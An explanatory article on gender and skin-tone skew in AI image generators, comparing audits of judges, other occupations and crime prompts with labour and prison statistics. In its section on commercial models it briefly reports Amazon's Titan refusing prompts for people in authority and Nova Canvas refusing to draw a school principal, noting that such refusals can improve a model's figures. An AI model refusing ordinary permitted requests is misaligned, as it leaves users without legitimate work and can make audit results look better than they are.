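# Gender and racial skew in AI image generators: women judges, crime prompts and the choice of a fair baseline

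## How an image generator decides who appears, and how researchers count it

Text-to-image generators turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. When the prompt specifies only a person's job, the pictures tend to show some groups far more often than others. This became widely known when Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass reported, in Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), that women appeared in about 3% of the images that the generator Stable Diffusion produced for the word "judge". In the United States, 34% of judges are women. FlowingData's *Generative AI exaggerates stereotypes* (2023), a short notice of the article, called its chart comparing generated images with reality "the biggest tell".

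The two percentages are harder to interpret than they look, because one describes software and the other a profession, and nothing in how the software works links them. It helps to know how the software generates an image of a judge.

### From web captions to a picture

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe collecting images with alt-text from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Alt-text is a short description that a website's owner can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines. They then scored how well each text fitted its image using CLIP, a model that converts texts and images into lists of numbers (embeddings) that a program can compare. Dropping the poorly matched pairs removed about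 90% of some 50 billion images. No step set or checked how many of the pictured judges were women, so the collection has whatever mix of people remained in the web's captioned pictures after filtering. Stable Diffusion's model card, the developer's published description of the model on Hugging Face, warns that because the captions are in English, "white and western cultures are often set as the default".

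Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the training method. An encoder first compresses each image into a smaller grid of numbers, which saves computing. The training program mixes random noise into that grid, and a neural network has to predict the noise with the caption as a clue. Training adjusts the network to make the average of this quantity as small as possible:

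‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ_θ(y))‖²

Here ε is the noise, z_t the noisy compressed image, t the step that fixes how much noise it contains, y the caption, τ_θ the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and ε_θ the network's prediction. The formula contains no term for gender, skin colour or the actual judiciary, but the network learns to use the caption to improve its prediction. If most training images captioned "judge" show men, the network will be wrong less often if it leans towards a man's face when given that caption and a very noisy image.

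To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from pure noise, and the network removes a little of it at each step, guided by the encoded prompt. After a few dozen steps, a decoder expands the result into pixels. A number called the random seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed gives a different picture, often of a different person. *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* (2024) describes a generator as a conditional probability distribution, p(Y | X, θ). Given the prompt X and the learned parameters θ, some pictures Y are more likely than others, and each run draws one picture from this distribution.

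Skew can enter before the model starts generating the image. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) point to the text encoder, which learned from internet data and may place "doctor" closer to male descriptions than to female ones. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) proves that, under certain smoothness assumptions, a strong enough skew in the encoder guarantees skewed images, so if the encoding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "woman nurse", most of the nurses generated will be women.

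In English, a prompt can mention a judge without mentioning the judge's gender, but a photograph of a face shows some skin colour, and viewers will nearly always read a gender into it. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, call such prompts underspecified and expect a model to fill the gaps with correlations from its training data. Their example is "a boss addressing workers", which might well produce a masculine boss. They also consider ways to keep the picture as vague as the prompt, such as drawing a stick figure or showing the person from behind, but few people who ask for a photo of a judge want either.

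This account fits Stable Diffusion, whose code and training data are public. Much less is known about the big commercial systems. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes a step called prompt expansion, which rewrote the user's words before the image was generated and added gender and race to some prompts. This is a form of *demographic steering*, which means any step a developer takes that changes which groups appear. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI declined to say whether its Images 2.0 model uses diffusion, the denoising method described above, or something else. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in general terms (public internet data, partners' data, and material from users and trainers) and includes no count of who appears in the output. Outsiders have to do that count themselves,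 and their results reflect the whole system, including any hidden prompt rewriting.

### One picture and three hundred

If a generator drew women as judges exactly as often as women sit on US benches, two pictures in three would still show a man, and five pictures in a row would all show men about one time in eight (0.66⁵ ≈ 0.125). A user who asks for one judge and gets a man has therefore learned almost nothing about the generator, because the proportion of women can be wrong only across a set of images. A single image can still offend in other ways. Hutchinson and colleagues note that a portrait of a black woman is harmless, and so are the words "an angry person", but the portrait may repeat an old stereotype when a generator produces it in response to those words.

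Detecting a skew takes a set of images, and Bloomberg generated 300 for each job. If a generator showed women as judges 34% of the time, 300 images would include about 102 women, give or take a dozen or so. Bloomberg's images of judges included about nine, or 3%, a shortfall too large to be chance.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, applied the same reasoning to minimal prompts. He ran "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, each with the word "photorealistic" added, 400 times each on both Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. In both systems, more than 96% of the people came out white, but Gemini skewed towards women and GPT towards men. A single picture from either system could not have revealed this difference, which shows why it is misleading to talk about what "AI" draws as if all generators shared one default.

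### An audit in steps

In this field, an *audit* is a study that generates many images from fixed prompts and counts who appears in them. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 occupations, including judge, and five neutral wordings for each, such as "a photo of a judge" and "a headshot of a judge". They ran every wording through each version with the same 20 random seeds, which produced 100 images per occupation in each version and 8,000 in total.

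Gupta and Brown found that the share of men varied between five phrasings of the same job, with an average spread (standard deviation) of 9.6 percentage points in the oldest version and 13.3 in the newest. Wording can account for only part of this variation, because with 20 images per phrasing, chance alone produces a spread of up to 11 points. Still, the result of an audit that uses a single phrasing may not hold for the occupation in general.

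The next step is to label each image. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, while Bloomberg's reporters sorted theirs by eye. Both methods record *perceived gender*, the gender that a viewer or program assigns, because the person pictured does not exist and has no gender identity. For skin, auditors usually assign a *skin-tone class*, a band on a scale such as Fitzpatrick (six types) or Monk (ten tones). A skin-tone class is not a race, and both gender and skin-tone labels can be wrong.

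Researchers use the labels to calculate an *output share*, the percentage of images for a prompt that show a given group. In the Bloomberg audit, women's output share for "judge" is 3%. An output share is an estimate, and its usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of images. The margin is about 10 percentage points either way for 100 images and a share near one half, and about 2 points for Bloomberg's 300 images and 3% share.

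The last step in an audit is to compare the counts with a standard. A *base rate* is the percentage of a real population that belongs to the group, such as the 34% of US judges who are women. A *reference distribution* is the mix that an audit treats as correct or neutral, and it may consist of base rates, equal shares or something else. *Bias Begets Bias*, for example, sets a minimum proportion for every group and accepts any mix that meets it. Choosing a base rate can also require judgment. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine US janitors, about 29% women, with maids and housekeepers, about 89% women. They used a weighted average of 46%, which doesn't match the share of women in either job.

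The literature relies mainly on two measures. The *workforce gap* is the output share minus the base rate, in percentage points, and is negative when a group appears less often than its base rate. For women judges it is 3 − 34 = −31 points. The *distance from equal shares* is |share − 50|, which doesn't show whether a group is above or below half. For the same images it is |3 − 50| = 47 points. The table adds two imaginary generators for comparison.

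| Women among the "judge" images | Workforce gap | Distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Stable Diffusion, as counted by Bloomberg) | −31 | 47 |
| 34% (matches US judges) | 0 | 16 |
| 50% (equal shares) | +16 | 0 |

No generator can match both the workforce and equal shares unless the profession itself is evenly split. Gupta and Brown found that from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the average workforce gap for women shrank from −27.1 to −20.4 points, while the average distance from equal shares barely moved, from 28.9 to 29.1. On the same 4,000 images, the newer model is a clear improvement if the goal is to match the workforce, but not if the goal is equal shares.

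### The world, the training images and an ideal

"The model is biased" can therefore mean that its output differs from the world, from its training images, or from some ideal mix. Writers easily shift between these meanings, partly because they use the same words for them. Gupta and Brown call the workforce gap an "amplification gap". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) uses "amplification" for output more skewed than the model's own training images, and the word is best kept for that meaning. A generator that showed 3% women judges because 3% of the judges in its training images were women would have a workforce gap of −31 points but no amplification.

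Engineers show how far the three can come apart. Seshadri and colleagues give an example in which women make up 10% of the engineers that Stable Diffusion generated, against 25% of the engineers in its training images. The base rate for US engineers, in the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown use, is 16%. So the output falls 6 points short of the profession, 15 points short of the training images and 40 points short of equal shares. The training images contained *more* women than the profession does, which rules out the simple story that the web under-represents women engineers and the model passes this on. (The 25% covers every caption that mentions the job, and Seshadri and colleagues themselves doubt that this is the right set to compare.)

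The comparison with training images has one great convenience, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, make explicit. They define bias as the observed proportion minus an ideal one. Write P_gen for a group's share of the generated images, P_data for its share of the training data and P_ideal for the share it ought to have. The change in bias between data and output is then

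(P_gen − P_ideal) − (P_data − P_ideal) = P_gen − P_data

and the ideal drops out. Two people who disagree completely about how many women judges a generator should show can still agree on whether it shows fewer than its training images did.

Counting cannot settle which distribution is ideal. The gap between the images and the workforce is a measurement, and it becomes a criticism only with the further premise that pictures ought to match the workforce, a view known as *proportional representation*. The view that each group should appear equally often, called *equal shares* (or "demographic parity" in many papers), also needs its own premise. Smith and colleagues use "bias" for the measured disparity and "fairness" for the standard, and they complain that many audits name a target without saying how large a miss would count as failure. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI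 image generators* (2025) criticizes the papers it reviewed because they all took equal shares to be desirable and none argued for it. This habit is common but not universal, since Bloomberg chose labour statistics as its baseline and gave reasons. Whether the 3% figure for women among generated judges is a fault, how large a fault, and whether it lies with the model, the web or the legal profession all depend on which comparison is meant.

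## Women judges and other high-status roles: what the audits found

The 3% figure for women among generated judges comes from a June 2023 audit of one generator. Other researchers have since counted the people in tens of thousands of generated pictures, covering hundreds of jobs and more than two dozen generators. They mostly agree that pictures of well-known, well-paid jobs show a smaller share of women than there is in the actual workforce. Their estimates of the gap differ, sometimes widely, and a few of the generators they tested overrepresent women.

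### The Bloomberg audit

Bloomberg chose Stable Diffusion because it is free and open to inspection, unlike competitors such as Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. Its reporters generated 300 images for each of 17 keywords, or 5,100 in total. Seven keywords were jobs that Americans usually think of as high-paying, including judge, lawyer, politician and CEO, seven were jobs they think of as low-paying, and three were words connected with crime. The reporters averaged the skin colour of each face and assigned it to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, treating types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. They judged gender by eye because automatic tools often label women of colour as men.

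Men outnumbered women almost three to one across the whole set. Images of most jobs showed mainly men, and the exceptions were low-paying jobs such as housekeeper and cashier. Lighter-skinned men were the majority in every high-paying job. Women were 7% of the generated doctors and 39% of real ones, a workforce gap of −32 points, close to the −31 for judges. The 34% for real judges comes from the National Association of Women Judges and the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Figures for other jobs come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which surveys households every month.

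The skin-tone results were less uniform. More than 80% of the generated CEOs and lawyers had lighter skin, and more than 80% of Americans in those jobs are white, so the model was roughly right there. It was far off for low-paying work. About 70% of its fast-food workers had darker skin, although 70% of real ones are white, and for social workers the figures were 68% and 65%. (Skin tone is not race, so this comparison is only a rough one.)

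Unexpectedly, "judge" was the only high-paying job for which Stable Diffusion produced more than one picture of a woman with the darkest skin type. At least two of the roughly nine women judges had that skin type, while the other six jobs had at most six such pictures in total, out of 1,800. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion.

The 3% figure comes from 300 images labeled by people, so it is a reliable count of what this generator produced for this keyword. It is weaker evidence about Stable Diffusion in general, because the article doesn't name the version the reporters used, and Gupta and Brown found that the wording of the prompt also matters.

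### Other early audits

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues had already tested Stable Diffusion on ten jobs, generating 100 images for each from the prompt "A photo of the face of" plus the job. To label the images, they used CLIP to calculate an average embedding for each gender and racial group from photographs of people who had stated their own gender and race, then assigned each generated face to the nearest average. This method classified 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the US workforce, and all of the nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants as women.

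The 99% figure is a rough estimate because the method allowed only three races (white, Black and Asian) and relied on CLIP, which is itself a component of Stable Diffusion. The results for cooks and chefs are more informative. In the US, a larger share of cooks than of chefs is white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the chefs were white. A model that merely exaggerated the workforce's racial makeup would have shifted both jobs in the opposite direction. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the images reflect a job's prestige.

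A larger audit, *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), avoided assigning a gender to the people pictured. It used DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion to generate portraits for 146 professions from the BLS list, then had a captioning program describe each picture. Among the captions that mentioned gender, women accounted for 38% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for version 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2. Women average 47% in the labour statistics for the same professions. A different program, which answered a question about each person's appearance, gave nearly the same shares, although fewer than half of its answers mentioned gender.

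An average over 146 jobs can hide errors in opposite directions, so it helps to look at each job separately. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) examined 43 occupations, with 50 images per job from DALL·E 2 and 50 from Stable Diffusion's first version. Three crowd workers labelled each image, and the study used the majority label. The share of women was within five percentage points of the US figure in only eight of the 43 jobs for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

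Sampling noise explains only part of this shortfall. With 50 images per job, a generator that matched the workforce perfectly would still miss the five-point window about half the time for an evenly split job and about a quarter of the time for a job that is 10% female. It might therefore have scored between 22 and 33 out of 43, far above the actual score of eight.

Naik and Nushi calculated a correlation of 0.84 between the share of women in DALL·E 2's pictures of each job and the share in labour statistics, and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Both models got the order of jobs nearly right, but in many jobs they pushed the share of women towards the extremes. DALL·E 2 produced almost no women as CEOs or computer programmers, while Stable Diffusion's nurses and housekeepers were almost all women. But Stable Diffusion showed *more* women than the workforce has among pilots, police officers and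 authors. On race, the crowd workers saw no Black people in 72% of the jobs for DALL·E 2 and in 37% for Stable Diffusion.

### Is status the right explanation?

Bloomberg's comparison of high-paying and low-paying jobs, like the comparison of cooks and chefs, suggests that generators remove women and darker-skinned people from prestigious work. The widest of the early audits, *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), fits that pattern less neatly. Zhou, Abhishek and colleagues made about 8,000 portraits with Midjourney, DALL·E 2 and a modified Stable Diffusion, covering all 1,016 occupations in O*NET, a US database of jobs. Women made up 23% of the people in Midjourney's portraits, 35% in Stable Diffusion's and 42% in DALL·E 2's.

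O*NET also sorts jobs into five zones by the training they need, and median pay rises from about $30,000 in the lowest zone to about $82,000 in the highest. The male majority in Midjourney's and Stable Diffusion's pictures shrank slightly as the required training rose, and in the top zone DALL·E 2 produced more women than men. These results don't fit the idea that status drove the skew, because the top zone should then have had the fewest women. The male majority was also smaller in science and technology jobs than elsewhere.

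This measures the distance from equal shares. Women hold 59% of real jobs in the top zone and about 40% in the others, so a generator can move closer to an even split in the top zone without moving closer to the real workforce. Still, it is too simple to say that generators show high-status jobs as male. The most likely explanation for the differing results is that the smaller audits picked famous jobs with a strong visual stereotype, such as CEO, surgeon and judge, while the top zone also contains many professions that few people could picture. Judges may be among the stereotyped jobs, but Zhou and colleagues cannot show it because two to four portraits per occupation and generator are enough to draw conclusions about a thousand jobs together but almost none about any single job.

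Their headline comparison of the 23%, 35% and 42% with women's 46.8% share of all employed Americans needs care for the same reason. A list of occupations gives a rare job the same weight as a common one, so a generator could match the share of women in every occupation and still miss 46.8%. Midjourney's gap is probably too wide for this to explain, but the weighting might matter for DALL·E 2.

The early audits' results also differ most for DALL·E 2, with 20% women in *Stable Bias* and 42% here. The two teams used different job lists, prompts and labelling programs, and their results don't show which of these matters most.

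### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

The findings above concern generators from 2022 and 2023. In a September 2026 audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion, Gupta and Brown found no steady improvement from one version to the next. Men appeared in 77.0% of the images from version 1.5 and 77.3% of those from 2.1, a difference that chance easily explains. The share rose to 81.0% in the widely used SDXL, which made better pictures than 1.5, and then fell to 70.1% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

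The fall in the newest version is less encouraging when one separates the traditionally male jobs from the traditionally female ones. Gupta and Brown report the average workforce gap for all 20 jobs and for the ten traditionally female ones. The average for the ten traditionally male jobs, which include judge, follows by subtraction.

| Version | Images showing men | Workforce gap for women, ten traditionally male jobs | Workforce gap for women, ten traditionally female jobs |
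|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | −13.1 | −41.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | −15.4 | −39.8 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | −16.5 | −45.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | −14.8 | −26.0 |

The whole improvement came from jobs such as teacher and social worker. In traditionally male jobs, such as surgeon and judge, women make up about 20% of the real workforce on average. Over four generations of development, their share of the people pictured in these jobs went from about 7% in the oldest version to 5% in the newest.

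Gupta and Brown's text gives no separate figure for women judges, but it reports that mechanic and pilot were the only jobs in which any version showed a higher share of women than the workforce has. Women must therefore have made up less than 34% of the judges in all four versions. That 34% is the workforce share from the BLS, and it agrees with the figure Bloomberg took from the judges' association and the court agency. This supports Bloomberg's finding that women were underrepresented among judges, but not the size of the gap, because the share could have been 3% or 30%. DeepFace also classed 68.8% of the pictured judges as white, the highest share of the 20 occupations, compared with 59.1% of all the people pictured.

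Pilots are again an exception. Women are 9% of US pilots but made up 12% to 20% of the pilots generated by the three older versions of Stable Diffusion, which fits the surplus Naik and Nushi found in the first version. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest version, women fell to 2% of pilots, below their share of the workforce.

#### Male teachers and social workers

The most surprising numbers in this audit are for jobs that women mostly do. Across the ten traditionally female occupations, 57.6% of the images showed men. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, women were 17% of the teachers (compared with 74% in the workforce) and 22% of the social workers (82%). In SDXL, they were 31% of the hair stylists (92%). Gupta and Brown report that six of these jobs had male majorities in all four versions, but their percentages support this only for cleaners, florists and hair stylists. Teachers and social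 workers had slight female majorities in the newest version, and librarians ranged from 33% to 79% men.

If these counts are right, exaggerated stereotypes don't fully explain the skew, because exaggeration should make the share of women higher among generated teachers than among real ones. The generators would also have a general bias towards showing men that sometimes outweighs the stereotype.

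The results for nurses give a reason to doubt Gupta and Brown's figures, though. Bianchi and colleagues found that 100% of Stable Diffusion's nurses were women, and Naik and Nushi found nearly 100%, but Gupta and Brown's nurses were 35% to 42% men. These audits used different versions and prompts, but another allows a closer comparison. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, also tested SDXL, sorted the pictures by eye, and found that all 50 of its nurses were women. Gupta and Brown found 40% men among 100 nurses from the same model. The difference is too large to be due to chance. The phrasing may explain some of it, since Hammad and Sowah's prompt was just "a nurse", but mislabelling by DeepFace is an obvious possible cause. Gupta and Brown checked 50 images by hand and agreed with the program on 48, but a random sample of 50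 spread over 20 jobs would contain only two or three nurses.

The hand-sorted pictures support part of the finding. In Hammad and Sowah's audit, SDXL's hair stylists and teachers did not differ significantly from an even split, although women hold most of these jobs. Men therefore seem to be overrepresented in some mostly female jobs, but the reported male majorities need a recount.

### The commercial models of 2025

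Most people who generate pictures now use commercial systems, and the skew varies a great deal from one product to another. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, gave the same 75 prompts to 13 models in July 2025, including Google's Imagen 4, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Amazon's Nova Canvas. A third of the prompts described stereotypically male professions, a third stereotypically female ones, and a third professions with no strong stereotype. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the software used to write the prompts and score the pictures. A human rater agreed with the software's scores on 135 of 140 images.

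Men appeared in 93.0% of the pictures for the male professions, 68.3% for the neutral ones and 22.5% for the female ones. The table compares a few of the models with the US workforce.

| Share of men in | Male professions | Neutral professions | Female professions | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 47% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 38% | 49% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 96% | 44% | 16% | 52% |
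| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | 67% |
| Recraft V3 | 100% | 96% | 24% | 73% |
| Average of all 13 models | 93% | 68% | 23% | 61% |
| US workforce | 81% | 50% | 17% | |

Each single-model figure in the table is based on about 25 pictures, so differences of ten points between models mean little, but larger ones are still informative. Gen-4 produced almost equal numbers of men and women overall, yet it was the most stereotyped model in the table. Nearly all the people it showed in male professions were men, and nearly all those in female professions were women. An overall share near 50% is therefore weak evidence that a generator is balanced.

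Contreras ranks Nova Canvas first because it came closest to equal shares of men and women in each group of professions. The ranking changes if the models are compared with the actual workforce. Nova Canvas showed too few men in male-dominated professions (64%, against 81% in the workforce) and too many in female-dominated ones (38% against 17%). Imagen 4 showed too many men in male-dominated professions but was almost exact in female-dominated ones.

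The averages also don't quite support the paper's claim that the models exaggerate stereotypes in both directions. The pictures for female professions showed 22.5% men, against 17.0% in the workforce, so they were slightly less stereotyped than reality, even though the paper's text reports fewer men than in the labour data. Either way, the difference was not significant in the paper's own test. The exaggeration is clear only for male professions, and the excess of men was largest, at about 18 points, in neutral professions. That fits the general lean towards men in Gupta and Brown's data.

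Contreras keeps the prompts private to prevent developers from tuning their models to the test, so outsiders can't tell whether the prompts included a judge. Amazon's older Titan model refused nine of the 75 prompts, mostly those for people in positions of authority, and Nova Canvas refused to draw a school principal. Because a refusal produces no image to count, refusing the hardest prompts can improve a model's figures.

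### An audit that found no exaggeration

In *BAFIS* (June 2026), Klassert, Ulges and Fu reached a milder verdict, finding that the models did not exaggerate gender imbalances overall compared with German employment statistics. They generated 21,140 pictures for 151 occupations with Midjourney v6.1, DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Playground v2.5 and FLUX.1-dev, using English and German prompts. Three of the five models produced more than 55% men, DALL·E 3 produced an even split, and FLUX.1-dev produced more women than men. For the English prompts, women's share ranged from 14% in construction and maintenance to 37% in business and management and 72% in healthcare and social services. In technical and engineering jobs, every model except Playground showed a higher share of women than the employment statistics.

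This seems to contradict the other audits, but the study's method explains much of the difference. The study compared broad sectors and could match the two sets of categories only approximately. A generator could draw every manager in a sector as a man and every assistant as a woman and still produce a realistic average. Two-thirds of the English prompts also described the work ("a person who manages finances for others") or asked for a group, instead of using the plain "photo of an accountant" form, and the study found that such prompts reduce the skew. For a user who types a bare job title, the audits that did the same are the better guide.

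German job titles usually have a masculine and a feminine form, and the masculine one often serves for both. When German prompts used the masculine form ("Buchhalter" for an accountant), Playground and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more than 80% men. This result may reflect German grammar as much as the models themselves. Grammar cannot explain the change in race, however. In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of white faces rose from 68% with English prompts to 97% with German ones. DALL·E 3 was the only model with a white share below half in both languages.

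These commercial models are no longer the newest. OpenAI has since released GPT Image 1.5, followed by Images 2.0 and 2.5. Balestri's 2026 test included GPT Image 1.5, but the prompts named no job, so the results cannot show how that model depicts judges.

### One model, opposite results

When Hammad and Sowah tested DALL·E 3 on 30 jobs, with 50 images of each, women were the majority in 28. Women made up 78% of the CEOs, 82% of the surgeons and 73% of the pilots. DALL·E 3 greatly overrepresented women compared with the workforce, whereas image generators usually underrepresent them. For "CEO", Stability AI's SDXL and Stable Cascade produced no women, and Meta's Emu produced one in 50. Hammad and Sowah included lawyers but not judges.

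Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025), in *The Digital Mirror*, also tested DALL·E 3 and got men in 272 of 311 pictures, or 87%. They chose occupations from Finnish statistics and grouped them by the share of workers who are women. Even in jobs where more than 90% of Finnish workers are women, women appeared in only 47% of the pictures. In jobs with a fairly even gender split, they appeared in 3%. When the researchers prompted for professors in various subjects, 42 of 43 were men, and so were 42 of 43 students.

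Sampling error can't explain the gap between these results, and the dates don't obviously explain it either. Leppälampi and colleagues made their pictures in March and April 2024. Hammad and Sowah made theirs while Google's suspension of Gemini's pictures of people, which began in February 2024, was still in force. The clearest difference is how the two teams accessed the image model. Hammad and Sowah used OpenAI's programming interface, which returned the rewritten prompts along with the pictures, so they could see that "A Doctor" had become a long description of a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. Leppälampi and colleagues typed their requests into ChatGPT, which puts another layer of software between the user and the image model. They suspect that getting only one picture per request affected their results, because a system can vary the people across a set of four, but neither team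 could test this from outside.

Conflicting reports that DALL·E 3 draws CEOs as women and as men were both accurate, because the results depended on when and how users accessed it. A figure for a commercial generator therefore means little without a date and a means of access.

The Finnish audit also included Ideogram, a generator that got little attention elsewhere, and its results were the closest to a real workforce in any of these studies. Women were 98% of the people pictured in jobs that are more than 90% female, 65% in jobs that are 60% to 90% female, 48% in the balanced group, 35% in jobs that are 10% to 40% female, and 8% in jobs that are less than 10% female. Each figure fell within the range for its group. Four pictures per occupation are too few to show much about any single job, and Leppälampi and colleagues still found that Ideogram's women smiled more and looked younger than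 its men. But on average, a publicly available generator could match the workforce's gender balance across a wide range of jobs in spring 2024.

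## Prisoners, drug dealers and terrorists: the images and the crime statistics

Labour statistics record the gender and race of workers in each job, so auditors can compare them with generated images of judges or nurses. Images from crime prompts are harder to check. Governments count prisoners, but there is no equivalent count of drug dealers, and "thug" is an insult that doesn't define a group anyone could count. The crime images are as skewed as many in the job audits, and reporters and researchers have still compared them with crime statistics, sometimes using the wrong ones.

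### What the generators produced

Bloomberg's audit of Stable Diffusion used the crime keywords "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". More than 80% of the inmates had darker skin. The "terrorist" images consistently showed men with dark facial hair, often in head coverings, though the reporters didn't count these features. The article gives no percentage for "drug dealer".

Bianchi and colleagues had already generated 100 Stable Diffusion faces for each of several similar prompts. "A thug" and "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned faces with stereotypically Black features. "A terrorist" produced brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an illegal person" also produced brown faces. They published ten randomly chosen faces for each prompt, enough to show a strong tendency but too few to measure it.

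A 2024 safety study did count, though its best-known comparison is misleading. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, ran ten popular Stable Diffusion models, including versions that hobbyists had modified, and used DeepFace to assign a race to the people in 8,000 images. Black people made up 25.45% of those in violent images and 12.36% overall. It sounds as if Black people appear twice as often in violent pictures as in ordinary ones, but the study had no ordinary pictures. Thirty of its 40 prompts asked for nude or sexual images, in which 7.93% of the people were Black, and the other ten asked for violence. Weighting the two groups by their number of prompts gives

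0.75 × 7.93 + 0.25 × 25.45 ≈ 12.3%

which is almost exactly the "overall" figure. The real contrast is therefore between violence and nudity, and it is wider than the published one (25% against 8%). How often the same models show Black people in a kitchen or an office remains unknown. The violence prompts also ranged from gangs to war, domestic violence and hate crimes, and the count doesn't separate attackers from victims, so no crime statistic is a proper match for it.

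Not every model followed the pattern. In Stable Diffusion 3, the newest of the ten, Black people made up only 0.42% of those in the gang-violence images and white people 48%. (With 20 images per prompt, 0.42% is less than one image even across all ten violence prompts, so the percentages must count something else, perhaps faces.)

### Newer tests

Researchers have run few crime prompts on the commercial systems that most people now use. Balestri's 2026 audit of Gemini and GPT, for example, tested only neutral phrases such as "a person". The recent evidence comes mainly from open models, some of them old. *GLEaN* (2026) tested SDXL and found that "gang member", "felon", "immigrant" and "welfare recipient" were significantly correlated with darker skin, while white-collar jobs were correlated with lighter skin. It also found a link between darker skin and angry-looking faces.

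Two 2025 studies report different results for the prompt "terrorist" in the generator Flux. In *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, more than 90% of the terrorists from both Flux and Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked Middle Eastern. In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed the person masked, so no ethnic background was visible. The prompts may have differed, and the second study covered only a handful of pictures. For "thug" in the same study, SDXL produced four Black faces in the style of a police file, while the two newer models were clearly less skewed. Together with the result for Stable Diffusion 3, this is only a hint that the association between crime and Black faces has weakened in some newer models.

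The association exists in the kind of data these models learn from. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) searched for 63 crime-related words in the captions of a large web collection, a predecessor of the one used to train Stable Diffusion. Men appeared with those words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict, and Black and Middle Eastern people were also overrepresented.

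### Who is in American prisons

Bloomberg used the wrong baseline to judge Stable Diffusion's images of inmates, 80% of which showed people with darker skin. Citing figures from the Federal Bureau of Prisons, it wrote that people of colour "make up less than half of the US prison population", which would mean that Stable Diffusion overrepresents them by more than 30 percentage points.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons runs only the federal prisons, which hold about 12% of US prisoners. It records race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, so Hispanic prisoners are also counted under a race, usually white. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026) lists 141,209 federal prisoners at the end of 2024, of whom 79,836, or 57%, were white. That leaves 43% for everyone else, consistent with Bloomberg's "less than half". But the report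 also lists 39,717 Hispanic prisoners. If all of them were counted as white, non-Hispanic white prisoners would number only 40,119, or 28% of all federal prisoners.

Other agencies count Hispanic people as a separate group. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Individuals in the Federal Bureau of Prisons* does this for people serving federal sentences in September 2025. *Prisoners in 2023* (Mueller and Kluckow, 2025), the Bureau of Justice Statistics' annual count, does the same for state and federal prisoners with sentences of more than a year. The table compares these counts. In its first row, Hispanic prisoners are also counted in the race columns.

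| Population | White | Black | Hispanic | People of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, end of 2024, race and ethnicity separate | 57% | 39% | 28% | 43% |
| Federal, September 2025, Sentencing Commission | 30% | 35% | 31% | 70% |
| Federal, end of 2023, Mueller and Kluckow | 24% | 32% | 34% | at least 70% |
| State, end of 2023, Mueller and Kluckow | 32% | 33% | 22% | 68% |
| State and federal together, end of 2023 | 31% | 33% | 23% | 69% |

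The white share is 30% and 24% in the two federal counts that list Hispanic prisoners separately. The figures differ partly because Mueller and Kluckow adjust the official records to match how prisoners described themselves in surveys. They also have no race data for 9,300 federal prisoners. Neither difference matters much here. In every row that lists Hispanic people separately, about seven in ten prisoners are people of colour, so Bloomberg's baseline was about 25 points too low.

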